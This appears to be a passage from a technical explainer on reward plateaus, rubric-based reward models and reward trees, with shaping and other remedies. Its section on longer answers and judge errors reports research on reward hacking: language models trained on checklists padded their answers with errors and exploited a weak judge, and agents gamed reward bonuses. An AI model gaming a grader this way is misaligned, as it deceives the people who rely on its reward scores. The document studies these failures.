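Scores that are only nearly equal can also slow a model's training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the model's average reward on that prompt. For a pass-or-fail test with pass rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so it falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50 percent to about 0.01 at 99 percent.

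They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over all prompts. If V falls from 0.25 to 0.01, this lower limit becomes about three times as long, other things being equal. The proof assumes exact calculations and very small updates, and the actual slowdown can be greater.

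To test the idea, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards. A large reward model provided the true reward. One of the other rewards ranked all answers in the same order as the true reward, but with smaller differences between their scores. Five more came from reward models trained on preferences.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Pairs of the model's own answers ranked correctly |
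|---|---|---|
| Five learned rewards | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59 to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True ranking, smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% |

The reward with a perfect ranking but low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, the gains from learned rewards leveled off sooner than those from the true reward and sometimes reversed. These results fit the aircraft experiments, where trees predicted more preferences correctly than networks did but trained worse agents.

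The variance depends on the model as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that one model can learn quickly from a reward while another learns arbitrarily slowly from it, if the second rarely writes the answers that the reward distinguishes. The same checklist can therefore give different scores to a weak model's answers but the same score to all of a strong model's answers.

### Saturated checklists

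This also happens during training, as a model improves until it meets most of the criteria. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write both answers and checklists, while a smaller model gave each answer a single score based on the checklist. Each prompt had eight answers.

In 24.5 percent of 32,653 groups, all answers got the same score. That score was at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5 percent of these groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 percent, so the checklists were far more often too easy than too hard. The share of groups with equal scores did not rise during training, but the checklists were also changing, and the average spread of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064.

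Chen and colleagues conclude that the answers met all the criteria. A small judge that gives most reasonable answers the same high score would produce similar figures, so some of the ties may come from the judge rather than the checklist.

The program also separates two kinds of ties by measuring how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If the answers are nearly identical, a better checklist would not help, because the model no longer produces anything else. If they vary but get the same score, the checklist may be missing something, and the program saves the prompt to train the model to write better checklists. Varied answers can also be equally good, in which case the tie is correct.

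*RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write scripts, tracks scores on individual criteria instead of totals. As training continued, more and more of the initial criteria had given full marks to all eight scripts at least once. At three points in training, the researchers trained one copy of the model further with the original checklist and another with a revised one. After 20 more steps, the copy with the revised checklist scored higher on fixed measures of quality in all three comparisons, so the original checklist had left room for improvement.

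*RuACT* (2026) divides a saturated criterion into finer ones, much as a tree learner splits a leaf. It keeps up to three new criteria that some of the current answers meet and others do not, and these share the old criterion's weight. The current answers therefore differ on each new criterion, but people may not care about the difference.

### Longer answers with more errors

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most detailed evidence of what happens to qualities that a checklist omits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the judge. They then evaluated the results with a panel of three still stronger models from different companies, none of which was used in training.

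For the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the checklists. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklists.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
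| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The checklists help explain why, since 90.2 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of the credit for containing things that answers earned rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share they earned of the credit for being correct or leaving things out fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

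A longer answer has more chances to include something on the list, and the checklist deducts little or nothing for padding. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with the credit for including things and none with the credit for avoiding errors. The trained model was still far from full marks, so length was not simply drifting among answers with the top score, as an agent's behavior can inside its best leaf. Omitting a quality from a checklist therefore leaves it to chance only if it has no effect on how well an answer meets the listed criteria.

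The panel's preference is not a neutral measure of quality, because even without the checklists, its instructions asked it to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. Someone who wants every possibility listed might prefer the trained model. The overall rating also fell much less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and describe the link between the checklists and the longer answers as a correlation.

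### Judges that make mistakes

The tests in a reward tree compare numbers, but deciding whether an answer explains a risk clearly takes judgment, and the models that grade checklists often judge incorrectly. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, graders of four sizes judged the yes-or-no statements correctly 44, 68, 75 and 94 percent of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, and their strong judge agreed on 92 percent of each.

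Random judging errors can hide a plateau. Suppose eight answers all meet ten criteria, and the judge gets 3 percent of its decisions wrong. The chance that all 80 decisions are right is 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9 percent, so in roughly nine groups out of ten, the scores will differ although the answers deserve the same score. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these accidental differences produce updates as large as real ones. The updates should mostly cancel out over many prompts. With such errors, a low share of groups with equal scores does not prove that a checklist is informative.

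A judge's systematic errors do not cancel out, because a model can learn to exploit them. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated what share the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Larger trained models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way on medical questions.

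The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for this kind of error by removing the required evidence from an answer and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

### Regions without visible edges

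A region of a checklist consists of all the texts for which the judge gives a certain pattern of results. In the example with ten criteria, up to 252 of these regions share the same score. Unlike the leaves of a tree, the regions are not boxes with thresholds that an engineer can read. Anyone can read the criterion that an answer must mention the main side effects, but which answers meet it depends on how the judge interprets "main" and "mention". Changing the judge can therefore change the regions even if the checklist stays the same.

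Omissions are also harder to find here than in a tree, because a text has no complete list of features to compare with the criteria. A person has to read high-scoring answers and notice what is wrong with them. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly argue that, when writing a checklist, it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

### The pull of the starting model

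Many language-model developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. The objective that Razin and colleagues analyze is the average reward minus λ times a standard measure of the distance between the two models. For a single prompt, the best policy gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

π_ref(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/λ),

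where π_ref(*y*) is its probability under the reference model. If two answers have the same score, the second factor is the same for both. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays as it was in the reference model. If a concise answer was three times as likely as a padded one, it remains three times as likely.

The penalty thus settles ties within a plateau, whereas the reward trees in the earlier experiments had no reference policy to settle them. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses the same idea to predict the effect of a checklist. It treats the trained model as the one closest to the original among those that satisfy the checklist often enough, so it predicts no change if the original already does.

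The penalty offers less protection when an omitted quality affects the score. Suppose the padded answer meets one more of the ten criteria, which raises its reward by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, its probability relative to the concise answer rises by a factor of 2.7, and the concise answer stays slightly more likely. With λ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the model almost always gives the padded answer.

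These ratios hold for the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. Some systems also leave out the penalty. DAPO omits it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

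## Ways to constrain behavior inside a leaf

Designers can change a reward tree, or the training around it, to give an agent more guidance inside a leaf. Each change helps with only some of three problems. The agent may fail to find a better leaf (stalled exploration), have several equally rewarded ways to behave in the best leaf (undecided behavior), or reach states that nobody considered when labeling (unanticipated states).

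### Soft output

The soft output of Kalra and Brown's trees smooths the steps between leaves. The reward of a state *x* is

R(*x*) = Σ *P*ₗ(*x*) × *r*ₗ, summed over all leaves,

where *P*ₗ(*x*) is the probability of reaching leaf *l* and *r*ₗ is that leaf's reward. At a single test, the probability of going to the upper side is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−β*z*)),

where *z* is the distance above the threshold and β is the steepness of the test. The slope of this curve is β × *p* × (1 − *p*). With a steepness of 10, the slope is 2.5 at the threshold, about 0.066 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.00045 at a distance of 1. The reward therefore changes noticeably only near a threshold, and the rest of a wide leaf remains a plateau for practical purposes.

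In the row of ten cells, the split lies between cells 7 and 8, at 7.5. Soft output gives these rewards:

| Output | Cell 1 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 | Cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft, steepness 10 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.9999997 | 1.000 |
| Soft, steepness 1 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

With either steepness, the best policy is now to go to cell 10 and stay there, as the designer wanted. But with a steepness of 10, an agent in cell 9 gains only about three millionths in total by moving on, far less than the usual error in its value estimates. A steepness of 1 gives a usable slope, but it also gives a reward of 0.38 in cell 7, where the reward should be zero.

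Near this split, the soft reward rises with distance from the worse leaf, whether or not people prefer the states further in. If the designer had wanted the agent to stop in cell 8, soft output would have led it past the target. The same tendency is useful in other tasks. Bewley and colleagues observed that in the aircraft task Chase, agents trained on the best preference-split tree flew just above the altitude limit of 50. With a hard reward, the agents gain nothing by keeping a safety margin, whereas a soft reward would fall slightly as they approached the limit.

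Soft output helps little in unanticipated states, because it levels off far from the thresholds. It also makes the reward harder to interpret, since every leaf contributes and an engineer can no longer trace the reward to a single path.

### Hard and soft output in two Atari games

Kalra and Brown always fit their trees using the soft output and take the hard output from the finished tree. Switching to the hard output therefore replaces the reward function they fitted to the labels with an approximation of it. In the large digit grid, the tree with adjustable leaves predicted 90.8 percent of held-out preferences correctly with the soft output and 81.8 percent with the hard one. The approximation is close when the tests are very steep. The tree with preset leaves had such extreme probabilities that its two outputs were nearly identical, and so were the results of training on them.

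Kalra and Brown compared the two outputs on harder tasks in Atari games. For each reward, they trained ten agents for 10 million timesteps with an actor-critic method and tested each agent for 100 episodes. They included T-REX, an earlier method that uses a deep neural network to learn a reward from preferences. The "balanced" trees were trained with the penalty on uneven tests. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

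| Reward used in training | Breakout: mean | Breakout: interquartile mean | Beam Rider: mean | Beam Rider: interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Balanced tree, soft | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Balanced tree, hard | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |
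| T-REX | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |

The best tree result in each game came from soft output. Kalra and Brown conclude that soft output trains better agents on complex tasks, and they suspect that hard rewards are too sparse.

The evidence for this is weak. In Breakout without the penalty, hard output had a higher mean and interquartile mean than soft output. In Beam Rider with the penalty, hard output had the higher mean but the lower interquartile mean, because a few very good runs raised the mean. Scores also varied so much that, if the standard deviations describe the ten runs, the difference between the soft and hard means is smaller than its standard error in all four comparisons. T-REX had the highest interquartile mean in both games.

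Smoothing also can't correct a tree that rewards the wrong thing. In Beam Rider, one of the tree's tests sent states with a yellow flash to a leaf with a reward of 0. The flash appears both when the player destroys an enemy ship and when the player loses a life. Many of the trained agents moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Some T-REX agents did the same, so the fault was not specific to trees. But Kalra and Brown could see the fault in the tree before training an agent.

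### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds a bonus to the reward to guide the agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over three moves, with discounting, the extra rewards add up to

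[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After *T* moves, the total bonus is γ^*T* · Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). The first term shrinks to zero in a task that continues forever, provided the potential is bounded. If episodes can end, the designer sets the potential to zero in every final state. In both cases, the bonus changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀).

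*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this does not make the bonus zero around a loop. Individual moves in a loop can earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

In the ten-cell row, let the potential be the cell number. An agent in cell 4 then receives 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 for going right, −0.4 for staying and −1.3 for going left. The original reward is 0 for all three, so the added reward steers the agent right long before it discovers the upper leaf.

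The bonus does not break the tie inside that leaf, so all 18 deterministic optimal policies remain optimal. For example, an agent that stays in cell 8 forever earns a bonus of −0.8 per timestep, which adds up to −8 with discounting. An agent that goes from cell 8 to cell 10 and stays there earns a bonus of 0.1, then 0, then −1 at every later timestep, and its discounted total is also 0.1 − 8.1 = −8.

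Shaping can still affect which of them the agent learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, cite a proof that shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the agent's initial value estimates. Those estimates can break ties, so this potential may well make an agent more likely to end up in cell 10. But the reward does not stop further training from moving it elsewhere.

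The planner from the aircraft experiments is an exception. It adds up ten timesteps without discounting, so the bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), and the potential at the end of the plan does not cancel. In the ten-cell row, such a planner would prefer ending in cell 10 to ending in cell 8 by 2 points. The extra term could also compensate for short lookahead. In the earlier example, where a barrier takes four timesteps to cross, the planner stayed put because crossing was worth 8 and staying was worth 10. It would cross if the potential at the end of the crossing plan were more than 2 points higher than at the end of the staying plan. A badly chosen potential could just as easily make it choose a worse plan.

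For learners that consider the whole future, shaping has an advantage over soft output because the tree still accurately describes which policies are best, so an engineer can read it on its own. This guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), whose method keeps improving the potential as the agent learns. A designer could therefore update the potential whenever new labels change the tree.

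### Tests of shaping in 2026

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much different potentials speed up learning. Their agents cross a 9-by-9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner. One task blocks the way with a line of lava and the other with a wall, each with one gap. Stepping into the lava ends the episode. The reward is 0 until the agent reaches the goal, where it earns up to 1 depending on its speed, so almost the whole grid is a reward plateau. The agents learned with PPO, the policy gradient method from the CartPole experiment, and saw only a square of nearby cells, either seven or five cells wide.

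One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, and another measured the shortest path around obstacles. A third bonus rewarded moving closer in a straight line but did not penalize moving away, so it did not have the potential-based form. The table gives the average success rate over training, with ten runs for each combination tested.

| Bonus | Lava, wide view | Lava, narrow view | Wall, wide view | Wall, narrow view |
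|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Pays only for moving closer | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.00 | Not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where agents without shaping often failed to find the gap. The straight-line potential, which does not account for the lava, gave no clear benefit. On the wall task with the wide view, agents already did well without shaping, so there was little to improve. With the narrow view, three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not establish why.

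None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned the task. An agent can collect this bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth, and doing so forever is worth up to about 2, which is more than reaching the goal is worth. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that bonuses paid at every step can favor longer episodes, and that even a single bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectories are best.

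Shaping also made the agent end up in lava more often early in training. In the first 500,000 timesteps with the wide view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9 percent with the shortest-path potential, and 53.3 percent with the straight-line one. The potentials rose from −1 at the start toward 0 at the goal, but lava also had a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. An agent halfway to the goal therefore got an immediate bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, compared with at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal. The bonuses add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an inexperienced agent can be slow to learn this.

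For a reward tree, the easiest potential to calculate is the straight-line distance to the best leaf, because the thresholds give the leaf's edges. These results suggest that this potential may not help much when obstacles such as the two walls in FoodLava block the way. A shortest-path potential requires knowledge of how the environment works, which a planner's model could supply.

### Slopes inside leaves

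A leaf can also contain a formula instead of a constant:

*r*ₗ(*x*) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + ...,

with one weight *b* for each feature. This gives the agent a direction throughout the leaf, which helps with exploration and removes most ties. It can also describe some true rewards with far fewer leaves. If the true reward is the average of 30 features, a tree with constant leaves needs at least 10³⁰ of them for a maximum error of 0.05, whereas one sloped leaf reproduces it exactly.

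The aircraft experiments by Bewley and colleagues indirectly support the idea. Trees with constant leaves fell furthest behind neural networks on the Follow task, where a single sloped leaf could represent the true reward.

A sloped reward is a weighted sum of features, however, so it is always highest on the boundary of a box-shaped leaf, either at a corner or, if some weights are zero, along a whole edge or face. This is a problem when the best state is in the middle. In Chase, for example, suppose one leaf covers all distances below 43.3, the learned tree's lowest threshold, and the ideal distance is 20. If the reward rises toward shorter distances, the agent closes in to zero and loses 20 per timestep. If it rises the other way, the agent stays near 43.3 and loses about 23. With a flat reward, an agent that settled at a random distance in the leaf would lose only about 11 on average.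 Slopes would work here only with another split near 20, so that the reward could rise toward that distance from both sides.

The slope's estimates are also least reliable at the edges. If the data are spread evenly over a leaf and the researcher fits a line to them, the standard error at either end is about twice that of a simple average. With *d* independent features, the standard error at a corner is √(1 + 3*d*) times that of a simple average, or 9.5 times for 30 features. The agent goes to the corner with the highest estimate, which will tend to be an overestimate.

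Slopes do not solve the problem of dividing credit either. In the corridor example, a line fitted to the equal shares of credit would be flat, so the agent would again have no reason to continue to the goal.

Slopes can do serious damage in unanticipated states. Many leaves have no outer limit on some features, so a slope on such a feature lets the reward rise indefinitely. The agent then has the same incentive as the delivery robot whose reward increased with its speed. A designer can prevent this by capping the reward at the highest value the formula gives within the recorded data. Slopes also make the reward harder to read, because 20 leaves with 30 features contain 620 numbers instead of 20.

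### A second objective for ties

A designer can keep the tree's reward unchanged and add a separate rule for choosing among equally rewarded behaviors. With lexicographic ordering, the agent first finds all policies that maximize the tree's reward and then picks the one that does best on a second objective. The name refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

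This method makes the choice definite, but not necessarily right. In the ten-cell row, three reasonable objectives lead to three different cells.

| Second objective | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|
| Move as little as possible | Cell 8 |
| Change actions as rarely as possible | Cell 10, because the agent keeps going right |
| Imitate a person who stops in cell 9 | Cell 9 |

An objective that penalizes effort is risky when a leaf is too large, because it makes the agent stop at the first edge it reaches. In the FoodLava experiment with a leaf that was too tall, an effort penalty would probably make an agent coming from below stop short of the food every time. This would lower the true reward but make the faulty leaf easier to discover.

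Subtracting a small penalty from the reward is simpler than computing a strict ordering, but the agent then weighs the penalty against the tree's reward everywhere. Suppose each move in the ten-cell row carries a penalty of 0.01. An agent in cell 1 still goes to cell 8, because the discounted reward there is 5.31 and the penalties for the seven moves total only about 0.05. If the row had another forty cells on the left, an agent in the leftmost cell would never set out, because the discounted reward would be only 0.079 and the penalties would total 0.099.

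Strict ordering avoids this conflict only if the agent can recognize exact ties. Learned value estimates are never exact, so the program has to treat actions as tied when their estimates are within some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 would cause the same failure in the longer row, since the value of going right from the leftmost cell is only 0.008 higher than the value of staying.

Smoothness and effort are often good candidates for a second objective because learned trees tend not to include them. For example, the trees that Bewley and Lecue learned from people's labels never split on an action.

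A designer who has no formula for good behavior can instead penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy, as many language-model developers do. The formula for the best policy has the same form as it does for language models, with an action's worth, including future penalties, in place of an answer's score. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy chooses every action with equal probability. Bewley and Lecue's agents had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.2 in all four tasks, so they already had a second objective, which was to act as randomly as possible.

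A reference policy that imitates the recorded trajectories can also help with unanticipated states. In the car example, this policy would give the sharp turn at 110 kilometers per hour a very low probability. An agent that stays close to the policy would avoid the turn, even though the tree does not penalize it. But the agent also becomes less likely to discover good behavior that nobody recorded.

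### Caution about leaves with little data

If a leaf's reward comes from very few trajectories, a designer may want to lower it before training. Bewley and Lecue calculate a variance for each leaf, which is the squared error from their splitting criterion, *E*ₗ, divided by the number of timesteps in the leaf. They use this variance only to choose which trajectories to compare, not to lower a leaf's reward directly. They add two standard deviations to each trajectory's estimated total reward and favor the trajectories with the highest results. They expect these comparisons to expose overestimated rewards so that later updates can lower them.

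The variance would also be a poor basis for doing so, because it measures how much the scores of a leaf's trajectories differ rather than how much evidence there is. If all the data in a leaf come from one trajectory, every timestep has the same share of the score and the variance is zero. Leaf 13 of the Chase tree has only one timestep, so it would look perfectly reliable.

The following invented example compares two ways to be cautious. The first subtracts twice each leaf's own standard deviation. The second divides a common standard deviation of 0.3 by the square root of the number of trajectories and subtracts twice the result.

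| Leaf | Trajectories | Estimated reward | Minus two of its own standard deviations | Minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 80 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.43 |
| One lucky trajectory | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Subtracting each leaf's standard deviations makes the lucky leaf look even better by comparison, while subtracting standard errors ranks the well-supported leaf first. The standard error has to be based on the number of trajectories, not timesteps, because all timesteps in a trajectory share one score and are not independent evidence.

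Moving uncertain estimates toward the overall average, a common alternative, can be dangerous in a reward tree. In Chase, the region below the safe altitude had data from only four trajectories, but its low reward was correct. Moving that reward toward the average would make flying too low look less harmful, whereas subtracting a margin would make it look more harmful.

Deducting reward from leaves with little data does not settle behavior inside a leaf, because every state in the leaf gets the same deduction. Unfamiliar states in a leaf that otherwise has plenty of data, like the sharp turn at high speed, therefore get no extra deduction. The deduction also discourages exploration, because the agent avoids leaves with little data. It then produces few new trajectories there, and the estimates stay uncertain. A designer can reduce this problem by having people label uncertain trajectories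 first, as Bewley and Lecue do, and using the cautious rewards only to train the policy that will be deployed.

### New labels during training

People can also correct a tree after they see how an agent exploits it. Bewley and Lecue tested this in online runs in FoodLava and LunarLander, where one of them gave 600 labels per run, about an hour's work.

In the first runs, where labeling ended at episode 100, the agent sometimes stopped short of the food in FoodLava and crashed in LunarLander. The second runs spread the labels over 300 episodes in FoodLava, which produced the tighter food leaf, and over 190 episodes in LunarLander, which produced the speed threshold of −0.55.

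The improvement did not come from having more labels early. The program requested larger batches as more trajectories accumulated, so by episode 100 of the second FoodLava run the participant had given only 67 labels. The first run had used all 600 by that point. The corresponding number for the second LunarLander run was 167. Most labels in the second runs therefore compared trajectories from an agent that had had more time to find the tree's weaknesses.

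These results come from one person and a single run for each schedule and task, so chance could explain part of the difference. The participant had also seen the first runs fail before starting the second ones, and may have watched for the same mistakes. The final tree in the second LunarLander run was used for only ten episodes, compared with 100 in the first. The true reward fell gradually in the first runs, so ten episodes may have been too few for a similar decline to appear.

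Stopping at episode 100 does not always cause a failure. Oracle runs in FoodLava and LunarLander used the same schedule, and their final true reward was slightly higher than in the offline oracle experiment for FoodLava and slightly lower for LunarLander. An oracle labels small differences more consistently than a person does, so a person's labels may correct a fault only after the person has seen an agent clearly exploit it.

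New labels can help with all three problems. They can add intermediate splits that guide exploration, divide a leaf in which people do have preferences, and cover states the agent has started to visit. They can't cover states the agent first reaches after labeling ends.

### Remedies and problems

| Remedy | Stalled exploration | Undecided behavior | Unanticipated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft output | Helps near thresholds | Helps near thresholds, but may favor the wrong states | Little effect |
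| Potential-based shaping | Helps if the potential takes obstacles into account | Leaves the same policies optimal | No protection |
| Slopes inside leaves | Helps where the slope is right | Usually settles it, at an edge or corner | Can make it worse without a cap |
| Effort or smoothness objective | Can hinder it if the cost is too large | Settles most ties, not always as people want | Little effect |
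| Closeness to a reference policy | Can hinder it | Favors what the reference policy does | Helps if the policy imitates the recorded data |
| Caution about leaves with little data | Can hinder it | No effect inside a leaf | Helps only if the whole leaf has little data |
| New labels during training | Can help by adding intermediate splits | Helps where people have preferences | Helps with states the agent visits before labeling ends |
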